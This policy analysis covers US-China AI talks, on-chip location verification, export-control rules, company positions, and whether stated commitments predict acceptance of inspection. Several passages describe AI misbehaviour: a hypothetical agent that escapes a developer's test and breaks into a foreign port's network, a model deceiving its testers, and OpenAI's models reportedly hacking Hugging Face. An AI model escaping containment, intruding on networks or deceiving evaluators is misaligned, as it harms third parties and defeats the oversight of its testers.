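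AI's cyber abilities led the American and Chinese governments to talk, but they may be a difficult subject to start with, because each government suspects the other of hacking it and a good test for finding software flaws is close to being a weapon. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers may be easier, because neither government wants such knowledge to spread to third parties. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for help with nuclear and radiological weapons in a top-secret setting. American officials would have to decide which parts of that work they could describe to China without revealing the secrets they were testing for.

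### What counts as an incident

The incident channel is the firmest thing the United States and China have agreed on, but its most important term is undefined. Stan points out that the White House fact sheet does not say what an incident is. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear how serious an incident must be, or what each side would tell the other. In talks before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but the published wording does not include this limit.

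An AI agent could escape from an American developer's test and break into a Chinese port's network. The US government might find out first. If it warns China, Chinese officials can shut the agent out and will know that the US government did not order the attack. But the warning also reveals what the model can do, and perhaps that the port's defences are poor. If the US government says nothing and Chinese officials find the intruder, they may conclude that the United States is attacking them. Bessent says he wants to prevent this kind of misunderstanding, and a definition would settle in advance that the US government should warn China.

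Harder cases would include a terrorist group using a Chinese open-weight model to plan an attack in a third country, spies stealing a model's weights, or a model deceiving its testers without harming anyone. Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, and it is hard to imagine either government reporting an operation by its own hackers.

A nuclear convention offers a precedent for such a definition. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states agreed on a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which China and the United States later joined. It applies when a civil nuclear accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter to another state's safety. The country concerned must immediately report what happened, when and where, and follow up with further details. Reporting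 accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. An AI version could cover only incidents likely to do serious harm across a border, and leave out military systems at first.

A government that stays silent about an accident covered by the convention risks exposure, because other countries can detect fallout with their own instruments, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. An AI incident may leave no trace outside the company where it happened. If no call came through the channel, it could be because nothing had gone wrong, because the developer had not told its government, or because the government had decided not to call.

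A channel also does not guarantee an answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. The AI channel would be more dependable if both governments named the offices that would staff it, set a deadline for replies and tested it with harmless messages. Neither has published such arrangements.

### The G20 in Miami

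As of early December 2026, Trump and Xi were due to meet again in the middle of the month, during the G20 summit in Miami. Any discussion of AI would have to share time with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which AsiaOne reported were still unsettled.

The G20 is unlikely to agree to a right to check, since its American hosts have asked it not to govern AI and Britain is aiming its Manchester Compact at the following year's summit. The bilateral meeting has better prospects. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call constructive strategic stability, according to Xinhua, and an annex to that plan could define an incident or set a date for an exchange on testing. If a Chinese readout also mentioned human involvement in military decisions, as Bessent's account did, both governments would have publicly committed to it.

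## The dispute over tracking and controlling AI chips

The United States and China disagree most sharply about AI chips that can report their location. American lawmakers want this feature so that smugglers cannot take chips to China unnoticed, while Chinese regulators treat it as a possible back door. Chips that can prove their location could also help both governments check an agreement on AI, since a verifier first has to know which chips exist and where they are. So far, governments have mostly discussed tracking as a way to enforce American export controls, which has shaped how Beijing sees the technology.

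### How location verification works

Most proposals measure how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows that this particular chip answered, rather than another machine.
3. The server stops the clock and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.
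4. Other servers repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all their circles overlap.

The calculation in step 3 is

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond through empty space and about 200 km through glass fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km, or within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre the whole way. The larger figure is safer to rely on because no signal can travel faster than light in empty space.

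Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because even at the speed of light a signal would need 17 milliseconds to go there and back. A reply that took 30 milliseconds would prove much less. Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer, so the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Johor on a congested network.

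A fast reply proves that something holding the chip's key was within a certain distance at that moment. It doesn't show what the chip is computing, who is renting it or which other chips are connected to it. The method also depends on the key staying secret and the servers reporting accurately. Someone also has to decide what to do when a chip stops responding, since it might have been diverted to a smuggler or just unplugged for repair.

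### Controls that block use

Location verification only provides information, but an on-chip control can also limit what the chip does, for example by refusing to start without a valid licence. In 2025, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who used to design chips, planned to have regulators write rules on both tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from booting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

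A failed location check may reveal to an outsider where some chips are, while a blocking function that fails, or that someone else gains control of, could stop a data centre from working. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes both risks and notes that the American government and its allies would use the same chips as everyone else.

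Blocking is also a form of enforcement. Two governments that only wanted to check each other's compliance would not need it, and a proposal without it would be easier to accept.

### Two uses for the same feature

A location check designed for export controls differs from one designed for an agreement in nearly everything except the physics.

| | Enforcing US export controls | Checking a mutual agreement |
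|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | American chips sold abroad | Advanced chips in both countries, whoever made them |
| What the check should show | No chip is in China without a licence | Each side has declared all its chips |
| Who gets the reports | The seller and the US government | Both governments, or a body they both trust |
| What follows a bad result | An investigation, a lost licence or a prosecution | Questions to the other government, perhaps an inspection |

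The two uses can also conflict. A Chinese company with 5,000 smuggled chips would have to declare them under an agreement, but American investigators could use the declaration to find them. The company would therefore want to hide the chips, and Beijing might well let it. An agreement would probably need either a ban on using its data to enforce export controls or an amnesty for chips already in China. No American official has proposed either.

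### The Chip Security Act

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that the government "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI hardware, to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern. The recommendation is cautiously worded and does not require chipmakers to do anything.

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on AI chips. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives with Foster in May 2025. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

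The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the Super Micro indictment a week earlier had made the bill more urgent. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but the unofficial tracker wtfvote.us records the vote as 42 to 0 on its page *Chip Security Act*.

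Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the March text. Rehman has no legal training, but the quotations make the timetable fairly clear. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, it would run roughly as follows:

1. **By December 2027**, the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them illegally. The original bill allowed 180 days for this.
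2. **Also by December 2027**, the department must have a rule on reporting. Companies would tell it when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering.
3. **By December 2028**, the department must finish assessing stronger mechanisms.
4. **By December 2030**, it may require those stronger mechanisms. In the original bill it had to.

The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the tracking mechanism, so it doesn't guarantee that any chip will report its location. The mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections of facilities, company attestations and signals from the chip. If Commerce accepted only attestations, tracking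 would depend on customers reporting truthfully.

Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which would give a company time to remove anything incriminating before the auditors arrive. She also notes that the text allows but does not require Commerce to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. She wants the record to be compulsory because it could help verify a treaty later. It would be only a partial chip registry because it would leave out chips in the United States, the ones a Chinese negotiator would want to know about first.

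The sponsors don't mention treaties. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman, Brian Mast, says the country needs confidence that its chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" and that the bill is about winning an AI arms race. Huizenga says the bill carries out recommendations in the Action Plan and that the administration gave technical help. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wants location verification to deny adversaries computing power.

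Supporters of tracking also make a commercial argument. The original text of the US Congress's *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to partner countries. On this view, a buyer in Malaysia benefits from tracking because the US government would have less reason to suspect the buyer of smuggling.

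The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a sponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account, so it rests on his recollection. It is still plausible, because Nvidia already had software that did something similar. In *Chip Wall*, a law journal note, Shao (2026) accepts that the bill may be well-intentioned but criticises its reliance on geolocation.

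As of early December 2026, the Act had not become law. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga had offered a version for the House defence bill that began with an assessment of possible mechanisms, starting on the day of enactment. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of bills on chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to add three bills to the defence package, and that the final text could appear within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since senators had been considering three chip bills that included it.

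### Beijing's objection

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the US government allowed the company to resume selling its H20 chip in China. The agency asked Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors in the H20 and to submit supporting documents. It said it was acting because American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and because American AI experts had reportedly said that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature.

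The agency published no evidence of a back door. Its complaint was partly about what Congress might require in future, and the Chip Security Act, introduced two months earlier, was an obvious example. The bill therefore damaged trust in American chips before it had led to changes in any of them.

State media developed the argument over the following weeks. The *People's Daily* wrote that Nvidia would have to offer convincing proof of security to win back Chinese users. In August Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of servers they thought might be diverted, and a Xinhua commentary accused the United States of using the chip trade for surveillance. Commentaries in these outlets reflect official thinking but are not government decisions.

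On the scale used here, China has come close to refusing American-controlled tracking and remote shutdown, because its regulator formally treated both as security risks. China has not addressed a tracking function that it helped design.

### Nvidia's denials and its location software

Nvidia denied the allegation at once. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that no government should ask for a secret way into a chip because hackers could find it too, an argument that applied to Washington as well as Beijing. He made an exception for optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

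Four months later Nvidia described software of that kind. Customers can install a program, later called Fleet Intelligence, that monitors the temperature, power use and condition of their chips and can show where they are. The Decoder reports that the program estimates location from network delays rather than GPS, and relies on the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data while a chip is working on it. The service is opt-in, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out, so a smuggler would not sign up for it.

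When Nvidia presented the service, it repeated its assurance that its chips have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. The assurance is consistent with the service, since a program that the owner installs and can remove is not a hidden function. But the software made it harder to argue that tracking is impossible. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

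Nvidia sells to both sides of the dispute, so with each denial it has to reassure Chinese customers without annoying Congress. Its credibility in Washington fell further in November 2026, when its co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. That executive used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

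### What the United States has allowed China to buy

American policy on chip sales has changed direction several times since the spring of 2025.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. Sales stop. |
| July and August 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 again, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. |
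| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the much stronger H200, with 25 per cent going to the government. |
| January 2026 | A new rule moves the H200 and similar chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. |
| May 2026 | The Commerce Department confirms that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad also need licences for advanced chips. |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts remote access to American chips and adds licence requirements for five countries. |

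Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the H20 sales in July 2025 by saying that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology. The argument is that a country that depends on American chips is less likely to build its own. Those who want tighter controls answer that China will build its own anyway and will use American chips to catch up in the meantime.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for selling an H200 to China. The total shipped to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory that is not under Chinese control must test a sample to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter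 says.

The rule complicates the case for location checks. Once the United States licenses some H200s for China, a chip located in Shanghai may be legal, so inspectors would also need a list of licensed chips. A Chinese company that wants the same chip for a data centre in Malaysia still needs a licence and faces a presumption of refusal. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the May guidance settled industry confusion about whether this requirement still applied.

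Beijing also made its own decisions about chip imports. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and later that month it reported that the government had approved a first batch.

The November rule addresses remote use of chips, which location checks cannot detect. Megaspeed rented out computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. A location check on a chip there would have correctly shown that it was in Malaysia, for example, even while a developer in China was using it over the internet.

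Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) therefore requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is

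12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

A data centre below the threshold has far too few chips to train a frontier model quickly. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid it by spreading customers over several buildings. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick found a higher risk of diversion. American companies' own facilities there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. To comply, data centres must use paperwork to find out who their customers are and who owns them, which the timing of a signal can't reveal.

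The administration was divided over the rule. Commerce's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stresses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. According to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), the rule came out the day Trump left for Asia, three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, and officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response.

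Congress may go further. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Senator Jim Banks had added it to the Senate's defence bill by July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). When the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its own chip export bill in January, its senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, welcomed a provision against Blackwell sales but was also worried about the H200, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell.

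These reversals give Chinese buyers a practical reason to reject on-chip controls. A company that ordered H20s in March 2025 would have seen the US government stop sales in April and allow them again in July. If the chips had contained a remote switch, the company would have had to wonder whether the next policy change would also affect chips it had already paid for.

### Where the companies stand

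Anthropic wants the strictest limits on sales. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee on December 2, 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor under American control that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. In his written statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he urged the government to keep Blackwell chips away from China, resist pressure to sell it the H200, and close loopholes that allow remote access to chips. He also rejected the argument that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, writing that the only addiction Beijing would tolerate was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology.

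Trump announced the H200 sales six days later. The administration eventually moved toward Anthropic's position on remote access. Anthropic had already barred majority Chinese-owned firms from using its models, wherever the firms operate, and Chhabra said this went against the company's near-term profits.

In his written statement, Chhabra supports export controls but does not say how to track the chips or mention location verification. He also wanted the largest possible American lead. That goal is hard to reconcile with the mutual checks that Anthropic's leaders have since begun to discuss, because it gives Beijing little reason to help verify anything. An agreement could coexist with export controls, as arms control treaties did with Western limits on selling technology to the Soviet Union, but the controls would make it harder to negotiate.

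OpenAI has been less consistent. In March 2025 it proposed that the White House keep advanced chips from China while making exports to democratic countries easier. That August Sam Altman said he doubted that export controls would work, because China could build its own factories or find other ways around them. OpenAI's most relevant technical statement dates from May 2024, when it called for AI chips that can prove cryptographically that they are genuine, so that a developer could keep a model's weights encrypted until they reached a trusted chip. OpenAI made this proposal to stop theft, but it is compatible with tracking because a location check needs the same kind of secure identity.

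Microsoft buys chips and runs data centres around the world, and its position reflects both roles. In February 2025 it asked the Trump administration to drop President Biden's limits on how many chips countries such as Poland and Switzerland could receive. In November it backed a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed the bill, which would have reduced its sales.

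Each company's position matches its commercial interests fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese developers, while Nvidia sells to them. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but governments should probably give more credit to claims that run against a company's own interest, such as Nvidia's reported private admission that tracking is feasible.

### Whether China would accept a jointly designed device

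China objects that a chip might contain functions its owner doesn't know about, and that the United States would control them. A device that both countries designed and inspected could in principle address both concerns. An Oxford-led group of researchers has proposed verification devices for data centres.

Open inspection would have to cover the finished hardware as well as the published design, since a factory could build something different. The usual solution in arms control is random selection. Each side picks some devices from the same batch to take apart and others to install. If one device in every hundred contained a hidden function, and inspectors took apart 300 and could recognise it, the chance of missing it would be

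0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or about 5 per cent.

Recognising it is the difficult part, because an Nvidia processor has tens of billions of transistors, too many to examine one by one. A simple separate device made with older technology would therefore be much easier to trust than a function inside the chip.

There is some evidence that Beijing could accept such a device. The *People's Daily* asked Nvidia for proof, which implies that proof might satisfy it. In its policy documents, China favours AI that people can monitor and trace. It already accepts international inspectors in its chemical plants under a convention that applies to every member.

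But even a device that worked as described would show a rival where China keeps its computing power. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger of a check revealing more than compliance. It would be worse at sites that mix commercial and military work. American export controls would still be in force, so the same data could lead investigators to smuggled chips. China would probably insist on a device that reports location but cannot block anything, equal coverage of American data centres, and a guarantee about how the United States uses the results.

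The American side may be harder to persuade to accept equal coverage. The Chip Security Act applies only to chips that leave the country. The January rule bars Chinese-controlled laboratories from even testing the speed of chips bound for China. Letting Chinese engineers inspect devices inside an American data centre would be a much bigger step, and neither the administration nor the bill's sponsors have suggested it.

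China's objections suggest that it would be more likely to accept a joint device than an American one. On the scale used here, both governments' positions on a joint device are "unaddressed".

### The effect of Huawei's chips

Even perfect controls on American chips would not cover the chips China makes itself. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Chinese developers also now rely more on Huawei, the country's main supplier.

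Chhabra thought the gap was still large at the end of 2025. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that production was probably a hundred times greater. His figures are now a year old, and he had a reason to stress China's dependence because he was arguing for export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

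Tracking chips is still useful for enforcing export controls despite Huawei's growth. People still smuggle Nvidia chips because Chinese companies will pay for them, and a chip that reports its location is harder to smuggle whatever Huawei produces. If Huawei catches up with Nvidia, both smuggling and the controls will matter less.

Mutual verification, by contrast, has to cover all of a country's advanced chips. If a registry included every American chip in China but no Huawei chips, China could still build an undeclared cluster entirely from domestic hardware. By Chhabra's ratio, it would need about 40,000 of its own chips to match 10,000 of the best American ones. If each chip drew similar power, the cluster would use about four times as much electricity, which would make it easier for verifiers to find by satellite, though this advantage shrinks as Huawei's chips improve.

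A separate device could work with either country's chips if its designers planned for both. Inspectors would also need to know how many chips Huawei makes, so they would have to count them at the factories of its Chinese suppliers. The United States has spent years trying to hold those factories back, and they are among the main targets of its export controls. Beijing would have to let American inspectors into them.

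## Whether stated positions predict what a party will accept

Stated positions are only a rough guide to what a party will accept. Companies have kept some promises and rewritten others, and governments have reversed their positions, sometimes after an election and sometimes without one. In the 1980s the Soviet Union accepted inspections it had refused for decades. A statement is a better guide if the speaker lost something by making it, or if it concerns what outsiders may do at the speaker's own sites.

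A party can sound more willing than it is, because the speaker gets credit for a promise at once, while a later government or chief executive may have to keep it. A party may also publicly refuse terms it would accept in a deal, because negotiators who expect to get something in return for a concession won't give it away in a speech beforehand.

A statement is evidence only so far as a willing party is likelier to make it than an unwilling one:

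odds after the statement = odds before × (chance that a willing party makes it ÷ chance that an unwilling party makes it)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a government would accept foreign inspectors, and it then declares that AI must stay under human control. If 95 per cent of willing governments would say this, and 90 per cent of unwilling ones, the probability rises only to 51 per cent. If the government instead admits foreign inspectors to one data centre as a trial, and 20 per cent of willing governments would do that but only 2 per cent of unwilling ones, the probability rises to 91 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the trial would still be much stronger evidence than the declaration even if the figures were quite different.

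### What companies promised and what they could show

The best study of company promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers eight commitments that sixteen companies made in 2023 and 2024, and divides them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what that company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

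The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which had signed last, scored 13 per cent.

The scores for individual promises are more useful for prediction. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero for protecting model weights, and eight scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies scored best on promises that matched their commercial interest and poorly on the promise closest to verification.

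A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some high scores are generous, since companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling them. The scores may therefore understate or overstate how well companies kept their commitments.

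The newest assessment of the Seoul commitments, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the twelve safety frameworks that companies published after the summit. It used 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall is technically avoidable.

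Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically write "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. The study assessed documents rather than conduct, and high-risk industries have had decades longer to develop their rules. California can now fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, but nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. Commitments this loose are hard to break, so keeping them reveals little about what a company would accept from an inspector.

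### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, withdrew its best-known promise two months later. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations.

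Anthropic's main reason against stopping development alone is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He believed the old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its weights against state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years. He thought the company could not do this without something close to a pause, potentially lasting years. He also writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. But he accepts that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

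Critics think it was more than an impression. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another says the change broke a meaningful promise, on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replies that there is probably some truth in such claims but that he has seen few specifics about who promised what. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

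The small print in Anthropic's old policy would have predicted the change better than the headline commitment did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. They add that Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. They were unhappy about the change at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

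Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had, and it promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its promises still changed quickly, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. The company has since put off training its next models from November 2026 to January 2027, although it had dropped its general promise to pause. Forecasts based on the 2025 text would have overestimated Anthropic's restraint, and those based on the February text might have underestimated it.

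The February policy also includes commitments that apply only when Anthropic "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". Anthropic can't observe its rivals' internal work, so someone would have to check them before those commitments could take effect. A conditional promise of this kind is a better sign than an unconditional one that a company would accept mutual checks, because it gives the company a use for them.

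### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dispute in October 2026 concerned three staff who had worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. After its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had asked METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, and OpenAI dismissed the three about a month later. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the hack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

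OpenAI said on October 1 that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On October 9, it described a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI has not published details of what each researcher did.

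The researchers dispute this in a joint letter and in separate posts (Forlini 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but would not put that in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Jasmine Wang says she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni worked on keeping advanced models possible to monitor and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

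All three deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They fear OpenAI may use the firings to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss employees who mishandle secrets, but it can also use confidentiality to silence employees. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

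OpenAI kept its word in one respect by letting METR investigate an embarrassing failure, and METR published its findings. But outside evaluators learn much of what they know from staff, whom the company can fire. Whatever the true reason for these firings, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. A promise of access therefore deserves more credit if it also states what staff may disclose and who protects them when they do.

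### Governments that changed their minds and governments that did not

President Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule on his first day in office, the clearest case of a position changing with the officeholder. Other positions changed without an election. The Trump administration stopped, allowed and again restricted chip sales, and Britain's Labour government has delayed the binding regulation promised in its manifesto.

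Some positions have lasted. China has claimed an equal right to develop AI since the Bletchley summit in 2023. The United States has rejected global governance of AI since September 2025, even while agreeing to an incident channel with China. The EU has kept its powers over general-purpose models, although it delayed other parts of the AI Act.

These positions lasted for different reasons. The EU's is hard to undo because repealing a regulation requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The Chinese and American positions are general principles, which are easy to maintain because they don't commit officials to any particular act. A government can hold such a principle for years without settling whether it would accept a chip count at a named site. How long a position has lasted is therefore better evidence of what a government will accept when the position is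 a specific duty officials must carry out.

### How Moscow came to accept inspectors

For most of the Cold War, Soviet leaders treated inspection as a form of espionage. Nikita Khrushchev rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial photography on those grounds. Moscow did make limited concessions, offering three inspections a year during the 1963 test ban talks and accepting observers at some peaceful nuclear explosions in a 1976 treaty. In 1984, almost forty years of Soviet statements still gave good reason to expect that American inspectors would not soon be stationed at a Soviet missile plant, but they arrived at one in Votkinsk in 1988.

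The table sets the three steps by which this happened beside the biological weapons protocol that the United States later rejected.

| Agreement | What outsiders could do | What the host could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm agreement, 1986 | Inspect military activities in Europe within 36 hours of a request, which the host could not refuse | Restricted areas and the inside of military installations; no state had to accept more than three inspections a year |
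| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Count missiles at listed sites, watch their destruction, and monitor what left one factory in each country | Unlisted sites and the inside of the monitored factories |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Measure the force of one nuclear test at the other side's test site | The design of the nuclear device |
| Draft biological weapons protocol, rejected by the US in 2001 | Visit declared laboratories and plants, and investigate suspected breaches | Some commercial and defence secrets, under rules that let the host limit access |

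Several things had changed by 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, wanted to cut military spending, and Western governments often cited Soviet secrecy as a reason not to sign agreements. Accepting inspectors removed that objection. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 showed how much damage secrecy could do at home. The armed forces also supported inspections, at least in public. In August their chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, went to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspections on its territory. This fits Vaynman's argument that political upheaval at home can make a state accept intensive verification.

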